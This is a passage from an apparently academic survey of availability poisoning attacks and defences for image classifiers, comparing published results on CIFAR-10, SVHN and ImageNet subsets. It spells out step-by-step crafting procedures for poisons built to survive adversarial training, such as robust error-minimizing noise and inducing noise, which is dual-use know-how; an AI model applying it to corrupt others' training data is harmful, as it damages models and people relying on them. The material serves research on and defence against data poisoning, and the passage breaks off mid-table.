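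The 79% accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for adversarial training in their main text comes from a harder test, in which they raised the noise limit to 24/255 but kept the defence at 8/255, because adversarial training at 16/255 or 24/255 has trouble converging even on CIFAR-10. Tripling the noise limit lowered accuracy by only about six more points. A network with 79% accuracy has clearly learned from the data, although Huang and colleagues describe the model as significantly compromised.

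The ratio between the noise budget and the defence radius doesn't determine the outcome by itself, since noise at 8/255 largely defeated a defence with a radius of 3/255 in Zhu, Yu and Gao's experiments. Perhaps a radius of 8/255 makes most faint patterns too unreliable to learn, but a radius of 3/255 does not.

### What adversarial training costs on clean data

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, each training step requires eight of these pairs instead of one, so training takes about eight times as much compute.

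Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on harder datasets than on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues cite figures from Mądry's laboratory showing that it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%, and they expect a further drop on poisoned data. A company that scraped a poisoned ImageNet and used this defence would get a working classifier, but probably not one that could compete with one trained on clean images.

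Even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on all 50,000 poisoned images gives only about the same accuracy as standard training on a tenth as many clean ones. Fowl and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on 5,000 clean images, and it reached 82.30%. Collecting a few thousand clean images is therefore worthwhile for a defender who can do it. Tao and colleagues recommend combining this with adversarial training, because additional clean images improved both standard and adversarial training in their tests on SVHN.

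Average accuracy also hides who bears the cost. Tao and colleagues warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

### Why ordinary augmentation fails

Many training programs already alter images at random to help a network generalize. Fowl and colleagues found that such alterations had very little effect on their poison. Accuracy was 8.11% with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. It was 10.09% with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, and 15.86% with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels.

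Mixup fails because it blends the planted patterns in the same proportions as the labels, so the patterns still predict the label. For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck is labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "truck", and its planted pattern is also 70% the cat pattern and 30% the truck pattern.

These methods restore more accuracy against some sample-wise noise. With Mixup, Huang and colleagues got 58.51% accuracy on sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 17.63% on the class-wise version. The 58.51% may depend on their settings, since Qin and colleagues measured 31.14% for Mixup on the same type of sample-wise noise.

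Fowl and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image by clipping its gradient and adding noise. Accuracy rose only to 24.61%. Limiting each image's influence doesn't help much when thousands of images share the same misleading feature.

### Five defences in APBench

More aggressive changes to the images can work. The table shows how five defences performed in APBench with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner had perturbed every training image. UEraser-Max applies strong augmentations and trains on the most damaging result, and AVATAR cleans the images with a diffusion model.

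| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 70.38% | 63.35% | 85.21% | 88.44% | 85.94% | 81.49% |
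| NTGA | 22.76% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
| Adversarial poison | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |

Robust error-minimizing noise is designed to withstand adversarial training. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image by much more than 8/255.

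Adversarial training is not the best defence against any of the nine poisons, and JPEG compression beats it on six. UEraser-Max is best on seven. Each defence's worst result also matters when the defender doesn't know which poison is present. The lowest accuracy is 77.99% for UEraser-Max, 68.72% for JPEG, 66.16% for AVATAR, 14.95% for adversarial training and 11.01% for greyscale.

### Greyscale and JPEG compression

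Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction as defences in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023). The defender applies one of them to the training images and then trains in the standard way, which adds almost no computation.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted sum, usually 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the poisoner raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the grey value changes by only 0.04, but raising all three colours by 8 raises it by 8. Greyscale therefore removes patterns made of colour differences and leaves patterns of light and dark.

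Converting images to greyscale is almost perfect against error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10 and useless against adversarial poisons. Its effectiveness also depends on the dataset. Against robust error-minimizing noise, it gives 92.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 19.59% on SVHN.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. Planting a random pattern of +8 and −8 changes in the pixels typically changes the strength of each wave by about 8. If the step is 80, as it can be under strong compression, any strength between −40 and 40 becomes zero. Most fine waves are weak in natural photographs, so they round to zero with or without the planted pattern.

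Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values themselves and works less well, with accuracy between 36.14% and 74.82%. If it leaves four levels per colour, each covering 64 of the 256 values, a shift of 8 still moves about one colour value in eight to a different level, or nearly 400 values in a CIFAR-10 image. That may be enough for a network to learn from.

Like JPEG compression, Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns, but in APBench it left accuracy below 22% on every poison except hypocritical perturbations. A blurred pattern is fainter but still present, and a network can compensate with larger weights. JPEG probably works better because its rounding can erase a weak signal completely.

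JPEG compression sacrifices some accuracy, much as adversarial training does. On five of the nine poisons, accuracy after JPEG is between 83.57% and 85.44%, although without a defence it ranges from 6.27% to 70.38%. This suggests that strong compression itself limits accuracy, because the network trains on damaged images and then has to classify undamaged ones.

Compression restores much less accuracy on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes with error-minimizing noise, JPEG raised accuracy from 2.94% to 31.73%, and greyscale raised it to 12.20%. Huang and colleagues reached 76.52% with standard training on 100 clean ImageNet classes, though in a different set-up. On synthetic separable noise, JPEG slightly lowered accuracy, from 38.52% to 36.83%.

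### Adversarial augmentation

UEraser keeps the inner maximization of adversarial training but searches a different set of changes. For each image, it draws K random combinations of augmentations T₁ to T_K and trains on the one with the highest loss:

min over θ of Σ max over k ≤ K of L(θ, T_k(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The augmentations reorder the colour channels, vary brightness or contrast unevenly across the image, and apply a randomly chosen standard operation such as a rotation. They change colour values by far more than 8/255 but keep the object recognizable. A network that relies on a planted pattern has a high loss whenever an augmentation destroys the pattern, so UEraser selects those versions of the image.

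Qin and colleagues invented UEraser as well as APBench, so its lead there needs an independent check. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, provide one, although they use the UEraser code from APBench. They compare it with a method of their own that learns which augmentations to use:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images until it has learned the shortcut, then freeze it.
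2. Give each of up to 18 augmentations an adjustable weight.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient steps to raise the frozen network's loss, with a penalty for changing the image too much.
4. Train the victim on images altered according to these weights. For the first 50 of 200 passes, draw several versions of each image and keep the one with the highest loss.

Dang and colleagues learned the augmentation weights on error-minimizing noise and applied them unchanged to the other poisons. As a control, they drew augmentations at random from the same set without learning the weights. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

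| Training data | Learned weights | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Adversarial poison | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

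Self-ensemble protection is a later attack that computes perturbations from several saved copies of a partly trained network.

The learned weights are mainly useful against the poison they came from. When Dang and colleagues learned new weights on NTGA, accuracy on NTGA rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, better than random choice but still below UEraser. A defender facing an unknown poison could also learn new weights, since the first step needs only the poisoned data. The figures for error-minimizing noise and the adversarial poison are identical in two of the columns, which may be a copying error.

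UEraser's three fixed augmentations beat the learned weights on all six poisons and random choice on five. On clean data, UEraser's accuracy is about three or four points lower than the other two methods', and the poisons reduce it by a further 1.7 to 8.1 points. UEraser therefore loses less accuracy overall than adversarial training does in most published tests.

UEraser's accuracy varies with the training setup, however. On error-minimizing noise, it reached 93.61% in APBench but 83.88% when Dang and colleagues tested it with their own training schedule. Changing which augmentations it used and their order lowered the second figure to 69.24%. Dang and colleagues also report that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needs 200 passes over the data with UEraser instead of 30. On 100 ImageNet classes with error-minimizing noise, UEraser's accuracy was only 44.07%, though that was the best result for that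 poison in APBench's comparison.

### Removing the directions a linear classifier learns

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed orthogonal projection in their 2023 study, which found that many planted signals are linearly separable. *Beyond Full Poisoning* describes its aim as training a model without the most predictive features. The defender first fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images. Its weight vectors, one per class, point in the directions that best predict the label. The defender then removes each image's component along these directions:

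x′ = x − UUᵀx,

where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same directions as the weights. If an image had only two colour values, (3, 4), and the classifier had learned the direction (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

With ten classes, projection removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the image remains. Class-wise noise also occupies at most ten dimensions, one for each pattern, so projection can remove nearly all of it if the classifier learns those directions.

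By the same reasoning, projection should fail when sample-wise perturbations spread over many more than ten directions, because another linear shortcut may remain after the first ten are removed. Autoregressive noise is a harder case because it isn't linearly separable, so the directions the classifier learns would have little to do with the rule that a convolutional network detects.

### Purification with generative models

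AVATAR adds noise to each training image, which masks the faint planted pattern. It then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. The model rebuilds the image from what it has learned about natural images, which don't contain the pattern.

In APBench, this defence was the best against the adversarial poison, with 87.75% accuracy. Qin and colleagues write that UEraser-Max and AVATAR generally surpass compression, but their figures support this only for UEraser-Max, since AVATAR beat JPEG on just four of the nine poisons.

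The main practical limitation is the need for a trained diffusion model. If that model was trained on clean images similar to the protected ones, the defender is indirectly using the kind of data that the poison was meant to withhold. The limitation matters less for ordinary photographs, for which public diffusion models exist, than for specialized collections such as medical scans.

An autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, could purify images in a related way. A faint pattern contributes little to reconstruction quality, so the autoencoder may not store it. But a pattern that many images share takes little capacity to store, and an autoencoder trained on the poisoned images might learn to reproduce it. APBench doesn't test this defence.

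### What successful filters reveal about the poison

Greyscale conversion works against fewer kinds of poisoning than adversarial training does. When it restores accuracy to 92%, the signal the network relied on must have been mostly differences in colour.

Greyscale conversion defeats error-minimizing noise, which supports the view that the noise is largely an arbitrary shortcut, since the features that distinguish cats from ships need not disappear in a black-and-white photograph. The adversarial poison survives greyscale conversion, as we would expect if it contains features of other classes, since a frog remains recognizable without colour. JPEG compression does defeat the adversarial poison, so the features that PGD adds must be weak or fine enough for strong compression to remove them. Natural features of the same classes survive JPEG well enough for the network to reach 84.08%.

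The role of linearity is harder to infer from these results. Dang and colleagues suggest that their learned weights transfer best to poisons that are linearly separable, as error-minimizing noise is. Autoregressive noise, which is not linearly separable, fits this pattern with 22.10% accuracy. But Yu and colleagues' linear classifiers perfectly separated the perturbations from NTGA and DeepConfuse, and the learned weights still did worse than random choice on both. The adversarial poison is the one good example, but its figure may be a copying error.

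If a defence relies on the form of a perturbation, a poisoner may be able to evade it by changing that form. Dang and colleagues note that a data owner could design perturbations that survive greyscale conversion, for example by making the pattern equally strong in all three colour channels. Adversarial training depends more on the size of the perturbation. The one-pixel shortcut exceeds the defence radius at a single pixel, and accuracy after adversarial training is then only 14.95%, almost the same as with no defence.

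## Poisons built to survive adversarial training

If a poisoner moves no image further than the defence radius, a model's clean error can't exceed its adversarial error on the poisoned data. A poison can still lower an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy in three ways.

1. The defender trains with a radius smaller than the poisoner's budget, so the bound doesn't apply. Robust error-minimizing noise, two later versions of it, and inducing noise all depend on this.
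2. The perturbation looks small to a person but is large in the defender's norm. The one-pixel shortcut, blurring and whole-image colour shifts work this way.
3. The bound applies, but the poison leaves no model with a low adversarial error for training to find. Entangled features, which draw the classes together, aim for this.

### Robust error-minimizing noise

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, adversarially trained networks on images with ordinary error-minimizing noise and tracked the training loss. The noise lowered the loss much less than in standard training, and at larger defence radii the loss followed the same curve as on clean images. They therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversary perturbs the image again:

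min over θ of Σ min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of max over ‖αᵢ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + αᵢ, yᵢ).

Here δᵢ is the poison, with budget ε, and αᵢ simulates the perturbation that the victim's adversarial training will add, with radius r. The poisoner also averages the loss over random crops and flips, since victims usually apply these to their images. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and r = 4/255, the loop runs as follows.

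1. Draw a batch of 128 images and give each one some initial noise.
2. Make five randomly cropped and flipped versions of each noisy image. For each version, run 10 PGD steps to find the αᵢ that raises the crafting model's loss the most.
3. Hold those αᵢ fixed, average the gradients of the five losses with respect to the noise, and move the noise one step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
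4. Crop and flip the noisy images once more, find a new αᵢ, and update the crafting model to lower its loss on the result.
5. Return to step 1, for 5,000 rounds in total. Then use the finished model to compute noise for the whole dataset.

Each round takes 561 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for the same group's version of ordinary error-minimizing noise. Crafting the poison took 22.6 hours instead of 0.4.

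The random crops and flips were essential. When the poisoner left them out, a ResNet-18 trained with a defence radius of 4/255 reached 89.41% clean accuracy, about the same as on unpoisoned data (89.51%). With them, accuracy fell to 48.16%.

### Accuracy as the defence radius grows

Fu and colleagues keep r below ε for a reason that mirrors the proof of the bound. If r is at least ε, the simulated adversary can choose αᵢ = −δᵢ and restore the original image, so for every image

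min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max over ‖α‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ + α, y) ≥ L(θ, x, y).

The noise then can't lower the crafting model's loss below its loss on the clean image. In their tests, setting r to half of ε protected the data most consistently.

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for two poison budgets. "Ordinary" and "robust" are the two kinds of error-minimizing noise, and the first column is the defence radius divided by the poison budget.

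| Ratio | No poison (8/255 test) | Ordinary, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | No poison (16/255 test) | Ordinary, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% | 94.66% | 16.84% | 24.08% |
| 1/8 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% | 92.37% | 22.46% | 26.30% |
| 1/4 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% | 89.51% | 41.95% | 28.31% |
| 3/8 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% | 86.90% | 52.13% | 31.50% |
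| 1/2 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% | 84.79% | 64.71% | 36.37% |

Robust noise does less damage than ordinary noise under standard training, but it keeps much more of its effect as the defence radius grows. When the ratio of the defence radius to the noise budget is one half, doubling both makes each kind of noise more damaging.

Fu and colleagues didn't test equal budgets, but their results for noise crafted with a smaller r suggest that the protection would mostly disappear. With a poison budget of 8/255 and r = 2/255, accuracy was 25.41% at a defence radius of 2/255, 46.18% at 3/255 and 75.14% at 4/255. With r = 1/255, it was 14.28% at a radius of 1/255 and 73.08% at 3/255. In both cases, a defence radius 2/255 larger than r restored most of the accuracy. If noise crafted with r = 4/255 behaves similarly, it would fail at about 6/255.

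The APBench results also support this, since accuracy after adversarial training was only five points lower on robust error-minimizing noise than on ordinary error-minimizing noise. APBench probably used a defence radius close to 8/255, because networks trained at 4/255 usually score about 88% on poisons that don't resist adversarial training, and none in APBench scored above 83%.

The protection also depends on perturbing every image. When Fu and colleagues left a fifth of the training images clean and used a defence radius of 4/255, accuracy was 88.09%. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 79.41%, so the perturbed images added almost nine percentage points. At a radius of 2/255, adding the perturbed images did not improve accuracy.

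A defender can also weaken the noise before training. With a poison budget of 16/255 and a defence radius of 8/255, replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood raised accuracy from 36.37% to 68.70%. Training on clean images with the same blur gave 74.74%. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 0.39 reached 62.76%, although the poison noise can have an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5.

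### Where the robustness comes from

In the loop of Fu and colleagues, the poisoner uses the simulated adversary twice, when updating the noise (steps 2 and 3) and when updating the crafting model (step 4). *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the adversary from each update in turn. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training at 4/255, with a poison budget of 8/255.

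| Perturbation during noise updates | Perturbation during model updates | Accuracy | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| Adversarial | None | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| None | Adversarial | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Random | Adversarial | 30.26% | 6 hours |

All the protection comes from adversarially training the crafting model. Making the noise itself withstand an adversary takes most of the computing time and weakens the poison. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise overfits to the narrow set of worst-case perturbations used during crafting. Their own method, stable error-minimizing noise (last row of the table), uses random perturbations instead.

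They also saved the crafting model and the noise at several points during crafting and measured how robust each was. Protection correlated at 0.95 with the model's robustness and at −0.58 with the noise's. This is weaker evidence than the table because all three quantities change together as crafting proceeds.

In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the problem to Fu and colleagues' crafting model, which they argue isn't robust at all. They reason that because r is smaller than ε, the model trains on essentially the same inputs as it would for ordinary error-minimizing noise. This is hard to reconcile with step 4 of the loop, which is adversarial training, or with the rise to 88.28% when Liu and colleagues removed that step.

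Their remedy is nevertheless similar. The poisoner first lowers the crafting model's loss on the noisy image with no adversary present and then adversarially trains the model on the result. Fang and colleagues call this a min-max-min problem.

They also add a penalty to the crafting model's loss:

(1/K) · Σ over k of ( f(x)ₖ − 1/K )²,

where K is the number of classes and f(x)ₖ is the probability the model gives class k for the clean image x. With ten classes, the penalty is 0.09 when the model is certain of one class and zero when it gives all ten the same probability. The crafting model therefore has to classify poisoned images robustly while learning as little as possible from clean ones, which should force the noise to carry all the information about the label.

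The table compares the three methods after adversarial training at 4/255. The poison budget is 8/255 throughout.

| Dataset | No poison | Fu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 48.16% | 31.92% | 23.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.50% | 27.10% | 20.25% | 23.00% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.62% | 41.66% | 37.82% | 31.64% |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-10. Part of Fang and colleagues' gain probably comes from the penalty. Liu and colleagues' variant with no perturbation during noise updates is much like Fang and colleagues' method without the penalty, and it left 37.90% accuracy, though the two implementations differ in other ways.

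All three poisons are much weaker against a DenseNet-121. The network reached 83.27% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 and between 72.42% and 82.38% when trained on the poisoned versions. On CIFAR-100, the stable noise of Liu and colleagues had almost no effect on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which reached 57.11% with the poison and 57.14% without it.

Both corrections are meant for a poison budget larger than the defence radius. Liu and colleagues assume this condition, and Fang and colleagues repeat the warning that the noise can't suppress anything without it.

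### Inducing noise

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, reasoned that adversarial training discards non-robust features, so a poison has to plant robust ones. They crafted adversarial poisons with two models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Poisons from the normal model had almost no effect on an adversarially trained victim, while those from the adversarially trained model lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

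This is the opposite of what Fowl and colleagues found for victim models trained in the standard way, where poisons from an adversarially trained model did little harm. In both cases, the stronger poison came from a crafting model trained the same way as the victim. This fits the non-robust-feature explanation, since a poison can mislead a model only through features that the model's training lets it use.

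The choice of wrong class matters too. The poison worked when Wang and colleagues assigned each class its own wrong class and pushed all of its images towards that one, but it failed when they pushed each image towards a random class, the least likely class or the most easily confused class.

Their full method, inducing noise, combines both findings with a crafting model that starts from random weights:

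1. Run 60 PGD steps on every image to lower the model's loss on the next class in the list.
2. Adversarially train the model for 30 steps to predict that next class from the poisoned images.
3. Repeat until the model assigns 99% of the poisoned images to the next class, then release the images with their true labels.

This usually takes no more than five rounds, less than one pass over CIFAR-10. With inducing noise, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 56.52% on clean test images, compared with 85.14% without poison. Under the same budget, its accuracy was 73.42% with error-minimizing noise and 78.83% with the poison of Fowl and colleagues. On SVHN, however, error-minimizing noise lowered clean accuracy more than inducing noise did, to 58.54% compared with 63.88%.

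Inducing noise is not a counterexample to the bound, because its poison budget of 32/255 was probably about four times the defence radius. The 85.14% accuracy without poison suggests a radius of 8/255, since Tao and colleagues measured 85.18% at that radius.

The victim's training accuracy also suggests that the poison exceeded the radius. Wang and colleagues report robust training accuracy above 90% on the poisoned images. If the poison budget had equaled the radius, the bound would guarantee more than 90% accuracy on the clean originals. The victim's accuracy on new images was 56.52%, and a gap that large would require far more overfitting than adversarial training normally shows on CIFAR-10.

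### Entangled features

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) challenges the view that a poison can hardly harm adversarial training when the defence radius is at least as large as the poison budget. It reports an attack that makes the data less useful for both standard and adversarial training.

The attack works with the features F(x) that an adversarially trained network computes from an image. The poisoner averages these features over each class y to get a centre μ_y. Li and colleagues describe two versions. The "push" version moves each image's features away from the centre of its own class:

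max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − μ_y‖.

The "pull" version moves them towards the centre of the nearest other class y′:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − μ_y′‖.

A cat image pulled towards the dogs resembles one from the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, but entanglement is meant to make the training images harder to classify by removing differences between classes, whereas a shortcut makes them easier to classify by giving each class its own signal. A small perturbation budget doesn't move a robust network's features very far, so many images presumably end up between two classes instead of crossing from one to the other.

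This difference explains why entanglement does not violate the bound. Entanglement keeps the adversarial error high, so the bound holds but guarantees little. The same happened in the earlier example of points on a line, when the poisoner moved the cat and the dog closer together.

In the two-Gaussian model, suppose one strong feature has mean y and 10,000 weak features have mean 0.035y, all with noise of standard deviation 1. A poisoner with a budget of 0.02 moves every feature towards the other class, leaving means of 0.98y and 0.015y. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 shrinks each mean by another 0.02. It therefore ignores all the weak features, which it would have used on clean data.

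| Defence radius | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.37% |
| 0.02 | 99.97% | 84.13% |

The bound still holds. With both budgets at 0.02, the clean error is 15.9%, below the adversarial error of 16.9% on the poisoned data. The poison plants no false signal and hardly affects standard training. A larger defence radius increases the damage, whereas it usually weakens a shortcut. This contrast fits the conclusion of Wen and colleagues that robust and non-robust features play different roles in poisoning standard and adversarial training. They propose a hybrid attack to poison both.

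In an independent test on CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues found no such damage. They crafted entangled features with a budget of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially at 4/255. The model's accuracy was 89.52% with the poison and 89.51% without it. After standard training, accuracy was 94.65% with the poison and 94.66% without it. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the poison lowered accuracy after adversarial training at 4/255 by about three points. Fang and colleagues conclude that perturbing features alone can't protect data for classification.

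Their test counts against any claim that entangled features work across the usual range of defence radii. It doesn't settle the claim about equal budgets, because they only tested defence radii up to half the poison budget, and in the Gaussian example the damage is small at that ratio. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey therefore overstates how well entangled features resist changes in the victim's training, unless its rating applies only to large defence radii.

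### Blurs and colour shifts

A poisoner can also avoid the bound by changing images in ways that the defender's norm measures badly. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi's *CUDA* (2023), short for convolution-based unlearnable datasets, blurs all the images in a class with the same small filter, using a different one for each class. The victim model learns to recognize the filter. Its accuracy was 99.91% on CIFAR-10 test images blurred with the filter for their class, but low on unblurred ones.

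A blur that looks mild can still change some colour values a lot. Suppose a filter gives each pixel 80% of its own value plus 10% of each horizontal neighbour's. Flat grey areas stay the same, but at an edge, a pixel of 50 with neighbours of 50 and 200 becomes 65. That change of 15/255 is well outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so the original image is outside the range that adversarial training at that radius searches.

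A blur is also a regular operation that a defender can partly undo. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, sharpened the images and filtered their frequencies before training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of ImageNet, this gave substantially higher accuracy than adversarial training.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUNE, a method that combines two perturbations. The "spatial branch" is close to the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues at 8/255, but it averages the gradients of five trained networks.

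The "colour branch" adds a constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image of a class. A particle swarm search, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far, picks the constants that make the networks favour the shifted class. The search penalises shifts that make an image look too different from the original by three standard measures of similarity, but these measures don't cap the shift at 8/255.

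The colour branch accounts for most of the resistance to adversarial training. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when Wang, Zhang and colleagues switched off parts of the method.

| Perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one network | 28.59% | 78.91% |
| Colour, one network | 32.41% | 42.47% |
| Both, one network | 26.28% | 40.70% |
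| Spatial, five networks | 12.77% | 77.50% |
| Colour, five networks | 20.70% | 28.96% |
| Both, five networks | 12.54% | 24.41% |

An adversary with a large enough ℓ∞ radius could cancel a constant shift exactly, so the shifts in these tests are presumably larger than the radius. A constant shift also survives JPEG compression better than fine noise does. Raising every value in an 8 × 8 block by 8 adds 64 to the block's flat component, whereas a random pattern of the same amplitude changes each component by about 8.

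The colour shift is easy to remove once a defender knows about it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalized each colour channel of every image separately, which cancels a constant shift, and then applied JPEG compression. With this defence, a ResNet-18 reached 67.97% accuracy. They count this as a success for the poison because accuracy was about 80% with other poisons under the same defence, but it is much higher than the roughly 25% reached with adversarial training.

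### Damage compared with standard training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran DUNE and twelve earlier attacks under the same training settings. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, for seven of these poisons.

| Poison | Standard training | Adversarial training | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 31.41% | 82.81% | 81.32% |
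| Error-minimizing noise | 18.26% | 69.72% | 78.91% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 25.81% | 59.12% | 80.99% |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 15.94% | 32.43% | 81.58% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 25.32% | 40.28% | 80.87% |
| CUDA | 25.48% | 49.32% | 43.31% |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 24.96% | 28.88% |

Every poison leaves higher accuracy after adversarial training than after standard training, including those designed to withstand it. Adversarial training undoes part of their damage even when the defence radius is too small for the bound to apply. The same holds for inducing noise, which left 13.1% accuracy after standard training and 56.52% after adversarial training.

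Adversarial training lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean, so the poisons' own effect differs more between standard and adversarial training than the raw accuracies do. In tests by Fang and colleagues, their noise lowered a network's accuracy by 82 points under standard training and 66 points under adversarial training at 4/255. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, robust error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy by about 68 and 41 points, respectively.

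The victim's architecture can affect test accuracy as much as the choice of poison. With stable error-minimizing noise, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 32.43% test accuracy, while a VGG-19 reached 65.03%. DUNE was more consistent, with 24.96% on ResNet-18 and 21.72% on VGG-19.

Resistance to adversarial training doesn't extend to defences that need less computation. JPEG compression raised the accuracy of models trained on data with stable error-minimizing noise to 81.58%, slightly higher than with ordinary error-minimizing noise, even though the stable version takes about 15 times as long to craft.

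## Poisons that keep accuracy but remove robustness

Robust error-minimizing noise stops lowering clean accuracy once the defence radius matches the poison budget. When Tao and colleagues set both to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2022, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 85.63% on clean test images with the poison and 82.17% without it. But the poison reduced its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, from 46.99% to 33.09%, which a defender who checked only clean accuracy would miss.

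Tao and colleagues call a poison that aims for this loss of robustness a stability attack. The poisoner wants to solve

max over δ₁, …, δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of E[ max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ\*(δ), x + ξ, y) ],

where θ\*(δ) now stands for the parameters that adversarial training produces from the poisoned images, and ξ is an adversarial perturbation of a test image. A delusive attack has no inner maximum, because it aims to raise the loss on unperturbed test images.

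These poisons target victims who train adversarially because they expect someone to attack the finished model. Standard training leaves no robustness to remove, since networks trained that way classified 0% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD, with or without poison. Tao and colleagues imagine an organization that releases data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

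Clean accuracy stays high as a side effect of the perturbation Tao and colleagues use, not because the definition requires it. The two-Gaussian model shows why this happens.

### How the poison cancels the defence

In that model, one strong feature has mean y and d weak features have mean ηy. Suppose the poisoner moves every feature by ε towards the correct label, so that the means for y = +1 become 1 + ε and η + ε. During adversarial training with radius ε, the worst perturbation moves every feature back by ε. The victim effectively trains on means of 1 and η, which are the clean ones. For every classifier whose weights are all positive,

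adversarial error on the poisoned data = ordinary error on the clean data.

Negative weights would only raise the error, so adversarial training returns the best ordinary classifier, with weights (1, η, …, η). The general bound on clean error holds here with equality, but it does not cover robustness, and this classifier relies on every weak feature.

With η = 0.01, ε = 0.02, σ = 1/3 and d = 30,000, the ordinary classifier's score on clean data has mean 1 + 30,000 × 0.01² = 4 and standard deviation (1/3)·√(1 + 3) = 2/3. The mean is six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier misclassifies about one example in a billion.

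A test-time attacker with the same budget moves the strong feature's mean to 0.98 and each weak feature's mean to −0.01. The average score becomes 0.98 − 3 = −2.02, about three standard deviations below zero, so robust accuracy is 0.1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have a robust accuracy of Φ(0.98 × 3) = 99.8%.

The table gives the outcome for several defence budgets. Robust accuracy is always for a test-time budget of 0.02.

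| Training data | Defence budget | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
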